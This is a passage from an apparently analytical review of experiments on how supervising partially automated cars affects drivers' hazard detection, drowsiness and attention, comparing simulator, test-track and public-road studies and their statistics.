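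The 2022 result is better evidence that sensitivity falls, because neither a stricter criterion nor inattention would increase false alarms. Guessing would increase them if drivers who had lost track of the task started pressing the button occasionally. That seems less likely than a real loss of sensitivity, but a count of hits and false alarms can't exclude it.

### A drive in which reactions did not slow

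Körber and colleagues got a different result in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015). Twenty people supervised partial automation for 42.5 minutes on a simulated six-lane highway while a reaction-time task measured their vigilance. Their reaction times did not change significantly over time, but their blink frequency, blink duration and pupil diameter did, and their minds wandered more. The researchers concluded that fatigue can develop without active work, but left open how it affects a driver's response in a critical event.

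Later writers have described the experiment less carefully. McWilliams and Ward cite it as evidence that drivers suffer a vigilance decrement under partial automation, and Eddine and colleagues list it as similar to the Greenlee and Biondi studies. The experiment does support a change in the drivers' state, but it found no effect on the measure closest to late braking.

With 20 drivers, the experiment could have missed a modest slowing, so it is weak evidence that reactions hold up. Both teams could also plausibly be right. A reaction-time task usually measures how fast someone responds to an obvious signal, whereas Greenlee's drivers had to decide from a brief glimpse whether there was a signal at all. A tired or bored person may still do the first well after getting worse at the second. The reaction task may also have given Körber's drivers enough to do to keep them responsive. Those drivers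 resemble the bored driver in the earlier motorway example, who is fed up by minute 35 but still brakes on time.

### Does an imperfect car keep its driver alert?

How closely drivers watch also depends on the errors they have seen the car make. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes an experiment in which 48 people drove through a simulated suburb with automatic emergency braking that, depending on the condition, missed some threats, worked perfectly or reacted to threats that weren't there. When the system was less sensitive, drivers were more vigilant and coped better with a potentially fatal failure. Higher levels of automation worsened drivers' performance, whichever way the braking system erred. The paper calls these cars Level 3, but participants had to monitor the system for failures, so their job was closer to Level 2.

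The experiment compared conditions rather than early and late parts of a drive, so it provides little evidence about the vigilance decrement. It is relevant to the response criterion, because a driver who has watched the system miss something has good reason to expect another miss and to act on weaker evidence next time. She may also have had some practice at stepping in.

A less sensitive system can let more threats through even if its driver is more alert, so greater alertness alone does not justify making cars less sensitive. Suppose one system misses 10 threats in 1,000 and its relaxed driver catches 70 per cent of those misses, so that 3 get past both. If a worse system misses 100 in 1,000 and its more alert driver catches 90 per cent of them, 10 get past both.

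### How much does the simulator task resemble supervision?

Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, examined how closely experiments on drivers' vigilance resemble classic laboratory vigilance tasks. They compiled 18 features of a classic task from the most-cited vigilance publication of each decade since the 1940s. For example, the signals are rare, brief, unpredictable and hard to perceive, and the harmless events are frequent and look very similar to the signals. The watch is long and monotonous, and the observer gets no feedback. They then rated 69 tasks on these features, drawn from 39 publications on drivers' vigilance. The publications date from 1967 to 2014, so most of them concern manual driving.

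In 39 of the tasks, drivers watched for a normal driving event and responded by driving, such as by correcting a drift from the centre of the lane. These tasks shared an average of 36 per cent of the 18 classic features, and the closest match shared 12. The publications gave too little detail to judge another 46 per cent of the features, and they stated a signal rate for only 21 per cent of these tasks. The other 30 tasks had an artificial signal or response, such as pressing a button at a tone, and shared 64 per cent of the features. The tasks therefore resemble Mackworth's clock largely because of the artificial signals and responses that experimenters add to the driving.

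Greenlee's task belongs with the artificial ones by this scheme because, although a stopped vehicle is part of driving, the button press isn't. The 2019 drive also has nearly all of the 18 features and closely resembles Mackworth's clock task. It is therefore a good test of whether the laboratory decrement also occurs in a moving road scene, which some psychologists had doubted. In 2014, Szalma and colleagues found that detection stayed steady among observers who moved through a realistic three-dimensional environment, and they attributed many decrements to artificial displays. But because the drive was designed to resemble the clock task, it can't show how often supervision on a real road involves similar conditions.

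The differences from a motorway push the result in both directions:

| Feature | Simulator drive, 2019 | Supervision on a motorway | Likely bias in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between hazards | 37 or 75 seconds | Often hours | Too few misses |
| Vehicles to judge | 15 or 30 a minute, each new | Several at once, changing slowly | Decline too steep |
| View of the hazard | A third of a second, in fog | Often several seconds, growing larger | Too many misses, decline too steep |
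| Response | Press a button | Choose an action, then brake or steer | Responses too quick |
| Cost of a false alarm | None | Sharp braking in traffic | Too few misses |
| Cost of a miss | None | Possibly a crash | Too many misses |
| Earlier experience | Practice with extra hazards | Months of the car coping | Too few misses at first, decline too steep |
| Distractions | None, phones handed in | Phone, passengers, scenery | Too few misses |

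Of these, the brief view probably exaggerates the decline the most. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s, from the experiments up to then, that detections decline when signals are fleeting but not when they stay in view until someone responds. On a clear day, a driver who looks away for two seconds can still see a stopped lorry when she looks back, whereas Greenlee's drivers had lost their chance after a third of a second. Researchers have also found falling sensitivity most often with fast streams of events. With slower streams, they usually find a stricter criterion.

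There is, however, direct evidence that drivers miss a larger proportion of hazards when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed experiments in which licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Hazards appeared in 50 per cent of the clips in one session and 4 per cent in another. The drivers missed about twice the proportion of hazards in the 4 per cent session, mainly because they wanted more evidence before calling something a hazard.

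Song and Wolfe used danger ratings from 48 other drivers to test whether this effect extends to very dangerous hazards. People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but even for the top quarter the miss rate at least doubled when hazards were rare and people were told after each clip whether they had been right. Without this feedback the effect was much smaller. A supervising driver gets feedback every time the car handles a situation without her, but she hardly ever learns that she overlooked something until it is nearly too late. If that teaches her to expect no hazards, her criterion on an ordinary commute may be stricter than any 40-minute experiment can make it.

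In Rice University's account of Greenlee's 2019 experiment, DeLucia suggests that people get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. That may well happen to owners, and it would add to the decline in hazard detection. The drivers in the experiment had little opportunity to become complacent, and they had no reason to rely on the automation because they knew it could not detect any of the dangerous vehicles, but their hazard detection still declined.

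Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator past roadside billboards showing brand logos, for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, then gave them a surprise memory test. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise the logos later. They looked at fewer billboards towards the end of the automated drive, but remembered them just as well. Supervising drivers evidently have attention to spare, and some of it goes to things unrelated to the traffic.

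An experiment with realistic hazard rates would settle much of this, but it would have to be very large. To show reliably that detection drops from 90 to 80 per cent, an experimenter needs about 200 hazards in the first ten minutes of driving and 200 in the last ten. If drivers have to intervene once every 150 to 250 miles, the rate that McWilliams and Ward cite, collecting that many hazards at 70 mph would take about 2,500 to 4,300 drives.

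## How soon does monitoring make drivers drowsy in a simulator?

Drowsiness is easier to time than missed hazards because experimenters can record a driver's eyelids and brain waves throughout a drive without staging emergencies. Still, reported onset times range from under 15 minutes to about 40, and one team found an effect on attention within five. Much of this spread arises because the teams measured different things and prepared their participants differently.

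### The first ten minutes

In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) looked for an effect of automation that appears too early for fatigue to explain. Twenty young adults did six simulated drives of about five minutes each on a rural road, three manually and three with partial automation. The order varied, with no more than two automated drives in a row. The automated car sometimes strayed slightly within its lane, and participants knew they had to monitor it.

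During each drive they also did an auditory oddball task. A short tone sounded every second. Four out of five tones were low, and the driver ignored them. The rest were high and came at random, and the driver pressed a button for each one. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response. The response to a single tone is too small to make out among the brain's other electrical activity, so researchers line up the recordings of many high tones and average them, which cancels out most of the unrelated activity. One feature that remains is the P3, a positive peak about 250 to 400 milliseconds after the tone. Researchers usually treat its height as a measure of how much attention a person gives to identifying the tone. It shrinks with mental fatigue and alcohol.

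The P3 was smaller in the automated drives. Driving mode accounted for about a quarter of the variation in P3 size that remained after other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.245), and researchers usually call any value above 0.14 large. The other measures of alertness did not differ between the modes. In both, drivers pressed the button after about 365 milliseconds and responded correctly to more than 98 per cent of tones. Their average sleepiness ratings were between 5 and 6 on the KSS in every condition.

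Because the order was random, any tiredness that built up over the session affected both modes about equally, so fatigue can't easily explain the difference. The direction is surprising because the P3 to a second task usually grows when the main task gets easier and leaves more attention to spare. The team suggests that the drivers' capacity had shrunk, as malleable-resources theory predicts, or that they were making less effort. Watching an unreliable car may instead have taken more attention away from the tones than steering did, but the drivers rated the automated drives as less demanding, which counts against this. The result concerns attention and gives no reason to think that five minutes of supervision makes anyone drowsy.

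*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) also found an early difference, in a much longer experiment. Its 28 participants drove manually for an hour and monitored partial automation for an hour, in one session and in counterbalanced order. The road was dark, with nothing visible beyond about 100 metres. In the manual hour, gusts of wind pushed the car sideways every 12 to 15 seconds. In both hours, participants pressed a button whenever a parked car stuck out into the lane, a task modelled on Greenlee's.

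In the first ten minutes, PERCLOS was already about two and a half times as high when people monitored as when they drove. Alpha power averaged 1.9 decibels higher over the hour, or about 55 per cent more power, with a partial eta squared of 0.72 in the standard electrode cap. Power was also higher in the faster beta waves and slower theta waves. Some of this apparently large effect of automation on alertness may come from steering, because alpha and beta waves weaken over parts of the brain when people move, and only the manual drivers had to steer against the wind. A difference present from the start fits this explanation at least as well as it fits drowsiness.

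### Where the figure of 15 minutes comes from

Researchers often write that automated driving causes fatigue within a quarter of an hour. For example, *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a Level 3 test-track study, cites earlier work as evidence of fatigue "after as little as 15 minutes". Goncalves, Happee and Bengler found something similar in *Drowsiness in conditional automation* (2016), an experiment in a fixed simulator at the Technical University of Munich. They classed the automation as Level 3, although participants had to watch the road the whole time, as they would at Level 2.

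The 15 people in the drowsy group sat with their hands in their laps during a simulated drive on an endless straight motorway without other vehicles, trees or billboards. Whenever they felt sleepier, they entered a new score on the Stanford Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. The drive continued until they reported at least 5. This took 13.3 minutes on average (the paper has "seconds", evidently by mistake), and less than 15 minutes for most of them.

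Scanlon's team had chosen conditions that encouraged drowsiness. Everyone in the group came between two and four in the afternoon, after lunch, and had drunk no coffee or energy drinks that day. They had not slept badly in the previous two days, but many people are sleepy in the early afternoon, and regular coffee drinkers may have been missing their usual cup. They also knew that the experiment was about drowsiness. A score of 5 is also fairly mild. In the version of the scale that the team used, it means sleepy but with no difficulty staying awake. The drowsy group's blinking and PERCLOS did not differ significantly from those of 16 other people who had monitored for only three minutes.

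No one in the experiment drove manually for a similar time, so it can't show how much of the sleepiness came from the automation. Fifteen minutes of steering along the same empty road after lunch might have made drivers about as sleepy. Drivers also differed widely in how soon they became drowsy, with a standard deviation of 9.3 minutes, even though the team treated them all alike.

Scanlon's participants, using the same scale, rated their sleepiness at 2.6 on average before driving and 4.7 after an hour of monitoring, still below the 5 that the other group reached in about 13 minutes. They had a parked car to judge every four to six seconds, which may have helped to keep them awake. The comparison is inexact because Scanlon's team averaged the ratings at the end, while the other team recorded when each person first reached 5.

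In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had participants monitor a monotonous simulated road for 20 minutes before each Level 3 takeover alarm. They say this setting encourages passive fatigue, but they don't assume that every participant was fatigued.

### After half an hour

The figure of 40 minutes comes from *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*. Its 48 participants each spent an hour in a simulator between nine and eleven in the morning, after enough sleep and a day without coffee or tea. Half drove manually and half used automation. Everyone had to brake when a picture appeared at the side, about once a minute, and the automation group had nothing else to do. In each group, 12 people travelled along a straight, monotonous motorway and 12 took a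 varied route through towns, tunnels and bends.

Between minutes 30 and 40, drivers with automation took 1.77 seconds on average to brake, and manual drivers took 1.41 seconds. When responses slower than two seconds were counted as errors, the automated group responded correctly 81 per cent of the time and the manual group 93 per cent. The differences were about the same between minutes 50 and 60. The partial eta squared for response time was 0.10 in the earlier period and 0.15 in the later one. Alpha power was also higher with automation in both periods, but only on the monotonous road.

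The effect may have begun before 40 minutes, because the first clear difference covers the whole period from 30 to 40, and the difference in response time between minutes 20 and 30 only just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The two groups did not differ between minutes 40 and 50. The researchers think that drivers noticed their fatigue and made an extra effort. Alternatively, pulling over every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire may have given the drivers a rest. With groups this small, the result could also be due to chance.

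The paper gives the same F and p values for all six comparisons of alpha power but describes two as significant and four as not, so some of these numbers must be wrong. It also proposes a level of alpha power above which a driver is passively fatigued. The researchers chose the level that best separated automated drivers on the monotonous road, whom they labelled as fatigued, from manual drivers, whom they labelled as awake, so it may detect automation rather than fatigue.

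The same paper reports that Körber and colleagues found fatigue after about 42 minutes, but that was the length of their drive and doesn't show when fatigue began. It also cites a study of highly automated driving by Vogelpohl and colleagues, in which observers judged from people's faces that fatigue took 15 to 35 minutes to develop.

Scanlon's brain-wave data suggest a gradual change that starts sooner. Averaged over both modes, alpha power recorded by the electrode cap rose by 1.3 decibels from the first ten minutes to the last. About half of that rise had occurred by the second ten minutes, and nearly four fifths by the third. This resembles the classic vigilance decrement, most of which occurs within half an hour. But the drivers were correct on about 99 per cent of the parked cars in both modes, perhaps because each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds.

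| Minutes | With automation | With manual driving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Smaller P3, no extra sleepiness | Larger P3 | Solís-Marcos and colleagues |
| 0–10 | More eye closure | Less eye closure | Scanlon and colleagues |
| 10–20 | Alpha power rising | Also rising | Scanlon and colleagues |
| About 13 on average | Self-rated sleepiness reaches 5 out of 7 (Level 3, primed to be drowsy) | Not tested | Goncalves and colleagues |
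| 20–30 | Eye closure clearly above its starting level | Also above its starting level | Scanlon and colleagues |
| 30–40 | Slower braking, more errors | Quicker braking, fewer errors | *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* |
| 60 | Self-rated sleepiness 4.7 out of 7 | 4.3, not significantly different | Scanlon and colleagues |

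### A lower start or a faster decline?

Automation could make drivers less alert from the first minute, or make their alertness decline faster. Either way, they become drowsy sooner. Suppose a manual driver starts at 3 on the KSS, gains one point every 15 minutes and reaches 7 after an hour. If monitoring makes her start at 4 and she gains points at the same rate, she reaches 7 after 45 minutes. If she starts at 3 but gains a point every ten minutes, she reaches 7 after 40. An experimenter who records only when she reaches 7 can't tell whether she started out less alert or lost alertness faster.

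A simple equation separates the two effects:

sleepiness = a + bM + ct + dMt

Here t is minutes of driving, and M is 1 when the driver monitors and 0 when she drives manually. The constant b is the immediate difference that monitoring makes, and d is the extra sleepiness it adds each minute. In the first case above, b is 1 and d is 0. In the second, b is 0 and d is one thirtieth of a point. To estimate d, an experimenter has to measure people repeatedly in both modes and test for an interaction, meaning a difference between the two slopes. Much of the literature doesn't allow this. Half of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward tabulate had no fully manual drive. In the three experiments in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people drove in both modes but rated their sleepiness only after each drive of about 48 minutes, so we can't estimate a slope within a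 drive from their ratings.

Solís-Marcos's team can show only an immediate difference between the driving modes. Sleepiness ratings rose and the P3 shrank over the six drives, but the team analysed this trend with both modes combined. Reaction times shortened until the fourth drive, probably through practice. Goncalves's team had no manual drivers for comparison, so it can show neither an immediate difference nor one that develops over time.

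Scanlon's experiment can test for differences in both level and slope, and most of its results point to a difference in level. Alpha and beta power rose in both modes, with no significant difference in slope. The gap in alpha power between monitoring and driving was larger than the change over an hour. Theta power rose at different rates in the two modes, but only in one of the two sets of electrodes, and the researchers warn that eye blinks can contaminate theta recordings from the forehead. Manual drivers also got worse at keeping to the centre of the lane, with their average distance from it growing from 53 to 62 centimetres.

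The eyelid data are harder to judge. PERCLOS rose from 0.05 to 0.11 during monitoring and from 0.019 to 0.034 during manual driving. The absolute rise was four times as large during monitoring, but the proportional difference was modest, since PERCLOS slightly more than doubled during monitoring and slightly less than doubled during manual driving. The team did not test the two slopes against each other, and the result might depend on whether they compared absolute or proportional changes.

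Response times to the parked cars changed at different rates over time when people were monitoring and when they were steering (partial eta squared 0.09). During the first 20 minutes, people responded somewhat faster when monitoring, but they then slowed to about the same speed as manual drivers. Their performance declined faster because they lost an early advantage that probably came from having less to do.

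The braking experiment with 48 drivers gives stronger support for a faster decline. Response times in its two modes started out similar and then diverged, as expected if monitoring tires drivers. However, self-rated sleepiness rose from 1.7 to 4.0 on a 0–10 scale across all drivers, with no significant difference between modes. I would not rely much on this experiment alone, because its statistics are doubtful and the gap in response times closed and reopened.

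In Greenlee's 2022 comparison, only the drivers using automation got worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones. This is the better evidence of a faster decline, though the study measured detection, not drowsiness.

### What the simulator adds

A simulator can make people sleepy even without automation. The driver sits in a quiet room, often in front of a dim scene, and knows that a crash would do no harm. A fixed simulator also lacks the movement and vibration of real driving.

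In *Simulator validation with respect to driver sleepiness and subjective experiences*, Fors, Ahlström and Anund (2013) had 16 people drive manually on a real motorway and in an advanced moving-base simulator. They drove in both places once by day, when alert, and once at night, when short of sleep. In the simulator they rated themselves sleepier on the KSS, blinked for longer and found it harder to stay alert. Their sleepiness increased similarly over the drive in both places, although blink duration followed a different course. In a journal article on the comparison, Fors, Ahlstrom and Anund add that the simulator and road differed more by day, when many automation experiments take place. In *Sleepy driving on the real road and in the simulator*, Hallvig, Anund and colleagues (2013) also found that ten drivers were sleepier in a moving-base simulator than on the road, according to both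 ratings and physiological measures.

Studies comparing simulators with real driving do not all agree. *Prediction of drowsiness using EEG signals in young Indonesian drivers* cites work by Davenne and colleagues in which self-rated sleepiness differed little between simulator and road. Its own participants, who had not lost sleep, still became drowsier during a simulated daytime drive, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulator. In *Beyond the time-on-task*, people felt more fatigued after 45 minutes in both a simulator and a real car, but time on task alone produced no detectable physiological change in either.

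If the simulator mainly makes drivers sleepier without changing how fast their sleepiness grows, comparisons between monitoring and manual driving in the same simulator are still informative, because both modes carry the same extra sleepiness. But no fixed correction can convert simulator minutes into road minutes. If the simulator adds one point on the KSS, a driver who gains a point every 15 minutes would reach any given score 15 minutes later on the road, and one who gains a point every 30 minutes would reach it 30 minutes later. The validation drives were also manual, so they can't show whether a simulator adds more sleepiness during monitoring than during manual driving.

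Drivers differ too much for a single figure to be of much use, even on one real road. In *Highly automated driving*, Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues simulated Level 3 or higher automation on a German motorway by having an investigator drive from behind a curtain. They told participants to relax and played them soothing music. Observers judged 20 per cent of the 30 participants to be drowsy, with eyelid closures of one to two seconds, within 15 minutes, 47 per cent within 30 and 60 per cent within 45. Twenty-three per cent never became that drowsy. The participants did not have to watch the road, so the percentages don't apply to Level 2. Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues compared partial automation with manual driving and found that automation had little or no effect on the fatigue of alert drivers in the daytime.

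## Does the same decline appear on test tracks and public roads?

On test tracks and public roads, partial automation seems to affect alertness less than in simulators. In one large experiment, 71 people new to the technology drove production cars on American interstates, and their average heart rate, brain waves and reaction times differed little between manual and automated driving. A later analysis, apparently of the same drives, found that reactions slowed more quickly with the automation on. Both findings can be correct, because reactions can slow faster in one drive than in another even if the average reaction times are the same.

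### Seventeen minutes on a test track

*Driver drowsiness in automated and manual driving* (Kundinger, Riener and Sofra, 2020) compared the two modes on a test track. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) cites that study as evidence that automation makes drivers drowsier, but its own track experiment found a reliable increase only at Level 3.

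Twenty-three people with no experience of automated cars rode in a prototype based on a Volkswagen Golf, on a track in Stuttgart. The car drove 2-kilometre loops at 50 km/h and slowed to 20 km/h in the bends. Each participant spent 17 minutes in each of three conditions, in counterbalanced order. For the Level 2 ride, the researchers told participants to supervise constantly and intervene if the system failed. For the Level 3 ride, they said the car would alert participants in advance if they needed to take over. In the remaining condition, participants drove manually at the same speeds.

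Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX 11 points lower at Level 3 than at Level 2, and 14 points lower than in manual driving. The difference of about 3 points between Level 2 and manual driving was not significant. Sleepiness on the KSS was 0.8 points higher at Level 3 than in manual driving. The pairwise tests don't support the abstract's claim that participants were also sleepier at Level 3 than at Level 2. Alpha power was higher and theta power lower at Level 3 than in manual driving, and again Level 2 did not differ reliably from either.

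The instruction to supervise made the ride more work at Level 2, but the team did not find less sleepiness there than at Level 3, so the experiment does not show that the duty to watch keeps drivers awake. The paper describes no difference in how the car drove at the two levels, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the instructions. Sleepiness at Level 2 may lie between the levels in the other two conditions, too close to both for an experiment with 23 people to tell them apart.

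The participants also had nothing else to do at Level 3. An owner of a Level 3 car could read or watch a film, which might be better for staying awake than staring at a track. Seventeen minutes is also short, because several of the simulator effects took half an hour or more to appear. At 50 km/h it amounts to seven laps at most, with a change of speed at every bend.

A second track experiment by the same group found a difference at Level 2, but in attention rather than sleepiness. In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) played tones that required no response to 30 people while they drove manually or used Level 2 or Level 3 automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, reports that the brain's response to the tones was smaller with Level 2 automation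 than with manual driving, although workload ratings did not differ. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found the same kind of reduction within five-minute simulator drives, so this early effect on attention does seem to occur in a real car too, though its cause remains uncertain.

### Four cars on two interstates

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, studied the same question on public roads. Their 71 participants were aged 21 to 64 and had never used partial automation before. They drove a Cadillac CT6, Nissan Rogue, Tesla Model 3 or Volvo XC90, and most drove more than one on separate occasions. In each car they did four sessions of about 20 minutes, two with automation and two without, on a busy interstate and a quieter one. They kept their hands on the wheel and watched the road in both modes.

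The team measured heart rate as a sign of arousal. To measure cognitive demand they used the detection response task, with a vibration on the upper arm every three to five seconds, and a statistic called RMSSD, which describes how much the time between heartbeats varies from one beat to the next:

RMSSD = √(mean of the squared differences between successive intervals)

If four successive intervals between heartbeats last 800, 830, 810 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 30, −20 and 30, and the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD) is about 27 milliseconds. RMSSD usually falls when a task demands more mental effort.

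None of the three measures differed significantly between the modes (p = 0.82 for heart rate, 0.19 for RMSSD and 0.10 for reaction time). Because the experiment might have been too small to detect a difference, the team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models predict the data. The Bayes factor for reaction time was 0.0002, meaning the data were 5,000 times as probable under a model that left out automation as under one that included it. The team describes this as extreme evidence for no effect.

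This figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The larger model included an overall effect of automation, but also allowed that effect to differ by age group, by car and by every combination of the two. That adds eight terms, and each one that fails to improve the predictions lowers the Bayes factor. For a single overall effect, a common approximation is

odds in favour of no difference ≈ √n × e^(−F/2)

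where n is the number of observations and F the test statistic. The experiment had about 384 observations, from 192 pairings of a driver with a car, each in two modes. With the reported F of 2.76 for reaction time, the odds come to about 5 to 1. They are about 8 to 1 for RMSSD and 19 to 1 for heart rate. The data still favour no average difference, but a modest one in reaction time remains quite possible.

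Some features of the design would also have kept drivers alert in both modes. Participants had slept for at least six hours and passed a course in defensive driving. They had a short break after every session, and in Mackworth's experiments a break restored performance. A research assistant sat beside them, and the arm vibration gave them something to do every few seconds.

The team subtracted the heart measures in each session's first two minutes from the later ones, to allow for differences between people and occasions. If the automation was already on during those two minutes, the subtraction would also have removed any effect it had from the start.

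### One set of drives, four conclusions

At least three other publications seem to describe the same experiment. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, commissioned a report from the same University of Utah team and published a summary of it as *Driver’s Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020). *This is your brain on autopilot* (McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) reports brain-wave recordings from 71 drivers in the same cars on the same interstates. Biondi and colleagues (published online in 2023) divided the reaction times into eight consecutive periods to see how they changed.

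Biondi's sample appears to be the same as Lohani's. Both had 25 women and 46 men, who drove the same four car models. Vasta and Biondi list Biondi's sample as one group with an average age of 40.8, which is halfway between the average ages of Lohani's younger and older groups. But they give the length as 160 minutes for one paper and 80 for the other, so the two analyses may not have covered exactly the same sessions.

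| Publication | Measures | Result with automation on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety | DRT, alpha power | Slower responses, more misses, lower alpha power | Drivers paid more attention to the road |
| Lohani and colleagues | Heart rate, RMSSD, DRT | No significant difference | Arousal and demand were comparable |
| McDonnell and colleagues | Theta and alpha power | No detectable difference | Drivers stayed engaged |
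| Biondi and colleagues | DRT in eight periods | Responses slowed faster over time | The vigilance decrement was greater |

If these are the same drivers, the four publications' results must differ largely because the analyses differed. The drivers were equally inexperienced in all four, the roads were equally busy, and nobody used a simulator. Alpha power was lower in one publication and unchanged in another, which suggests that any overall difference was small enough to depend on how the researchers processed the recordings.

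The questionnaire results also conflict. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, participants found automated driving more exciting than manual driving but were also more nervous. Lohani and colleagues report that participants were no more anxious, nervous or bored with automation, and no less stressed. In both accounts, the drivers were wary of the cars. More than 80 per cent said that they would not be comfortable using the automation without watching it closely. Drivers this wary are unlikely to doze off in the first 20 minutes, but owners who have used the system for a year may be less wary.

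### How an average hides a decline

Suppose a driver's reaction time when driving manually is 400 milliseconds in the first of eight periods and rises by 2 milliseconds per period. With automation, she has less to do at first and starts at 386 milliseconds, but her reaction time rises by 6 milliseconds per period.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
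| Manual (ms) | 400 | 402 | 404 | 406 | 408 | 410 | 412 | 414 | 407 |
| Automated (ms) | 386 | 392 | 398 | 404 | 410 | 416 | 422 | 428 | 407 |

The averages are identical, but by the last period the supervising driver is 14 milliseconds slower and the gap is widening. An experimenter who compares only the averages will miss this and conclude that automation makes no difference.

The equation that separates an immediate effect from a gradual one explains why. If b is the immediate difference that automation makes, d the extra change in each period, and T the number of periods that have passed by the end, then

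average difference = b + dT/2

Here b is −14, d is 4 and T is 7, so the two parts cancel exactly. An average can be misleading even when they don't cancel. If the driver had started at 400 milliseconds in both modes, the average difference would have been 14 milliseconds, only half the gap at the end of the drive.

Such an early advantage is plausible. In Scanlon's simulator experiment, people judged parked cars faster when monitoring than when steering, but only for about the first 20 minutes. Vasta and Biondi list a simulator study by Zhao and colleagues in which drivers with automation responded faster during the first ten minutes of an hour, although the overall averages did not differ. They also list the simulator experiment with 48 drivers that found slower braking between minutes 30 and 40. Average response times over the full hour did not differ in that experiment either.

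Lohani and colleagues considered including time in their models but left it out. They report that it explained no significant variation and that they had no theoretical or empirical reason to include it, although eighty years of research on the vigilance decrement would seem to provide one. They don't say whether they tested for a difference in slope between the modes, which a test of time alone would not reveal. In the table above, for instance, such a test could show that drivers slow by 4 milliseconds per period on average, but not that they slow three times as fast with automation.

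Biondi's team did test for the difference in slope and found it. They also found an overall change in reaction times over time, which Lohani's team did not. Biondi's analysis is better suited to detecting a vigilance decrement, but it should not carry too much weight by itself, because reaction times and their course over time also depended on the car. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the team attributes the differences between cars to the design of their interfaces. Both waning vigilance and the design of a dashboard can evidently affect this measure.

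Another on-road experiment had the opposite result. Vasta and Biondi describe a study of 30 drivers, also led by McDonnell, in which responses were slower overall with automation but became faster over time, a change not seen in manual driving. These drivers were also new to automation, so they may have found the system demanding at first and then got used to it. If so, learning would shorten reaction times while a loss of vigilance would lengthen them, and the trend measured in beginners would depend on which effect was stronger. To separate the two, researchers could let people practise for several weeks and then measure the trend within a single long drive.

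Judging by their ages and sexes, the same 30 drivers also appear to have taken part in a six- to eight-week study by Cooper and colleagues, which involved at least 40 minutes of driving a day. Researchers coded signs of fatigue from video and found no difference between partial automation and manual driving. This is the best evidence here that ordinary use of partial automation does not tire drivers much more than manual driving does, although coding visible signs such as yawning would not detect a driver who is awake but no longer checking the car.

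### What a slow button press means

The researchers also disagree about what their measures show. In the detection response task, a driver who takes longer to press the button has less attention available for the vibration, but the task does not show what the rest of the driver's attention is on.

Under the international standard for the task, slower responses mean a higher workload. Vasta and Biondi describe an on-road study of 16 drivers in which Stapel and colleagues applied this interpretation. Drivers responded more slowly with automation, and the team concluded that monitoring is more demanding than driving, although experienced users had rated it as less demanding. Biondi and colleagues reported a similar slowing in 2018 but took it as a sign of lower workload, reasoning that drivers with too little to do disengage. In their later paper, they interpreted a faster slowing of responses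 as a vigilance decrement. Vasta and Biondi then write in their meta-analysis that this same result arguably indicates greater workload over time.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety interprets the slower responses and additional misses as a good sign. Drivers were not allowed to use their phones or do anything else distracting, so the report assumes that they were attending to the traffic instead of the button task. This is possible, but they could also have been daydreaming. Lower alpha power supports the foundation's interpretation to some extent, since alpha tends to weaken when people look attentively at something. However, McDonnell's team found no change in alpha.

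Lohani and colleagues specified in advance how to distinguish high workload from low arousal. Both slow the button press, but high workload should also raise heart rate and lower RMSSD, whereas boredom or drowsiness should do the reverse. Neither heart measure changed on average, so the averages can't distinguish these explanations for the drive as a whole. The team recorded heartbeats throughout, however, so the data might still distinguish them for the decline if someone divided the recordings into the same eight periods that Biondi used for reaction times. A rise in RMSSD as responses slowed would favour disengagement, and a fall would favour growing workload.

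Lohani's team warns that heart-rate variability rises both when a driver is relaxed but watching well and when a driver has stopped watching, so heart measures can't distinguish the two. Only a test of what drivers notice on the road can, and none of the four publications reports one. If slower responses mean closer attention to the traffic, drivers should detect at least as many hazards with automation as without it. In Greenlee's 2022 simulator experiment, however, drivers became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones.

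### What alpha power means

Studies also interpret alpha power differently. Figalová and colleagues treat an increase over the front of the head as a sign of fatigue. McDonnell and colleagues recorded alpha further back, over the parietal region, and took lower alpha to mean greater visual engagement. They checked their equipment by having participants close their eyes for four minutes, which raised alpha as expected. Vasta and Biondi associate higher alpha with both fatigue and greater workload. A rise in alpha could therefore be read as a sign that a driver is working harder or that she is less visually engaged, depending on the study.

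Steering complicates this further, because the movement can lower a manual driver's alpha even if she is no more alert than a supervising driver. Participants in Lohani and McDonnell's experiment kept their hands on the wheel in both modes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because steering takes more movement than resting a hand on the wheel.

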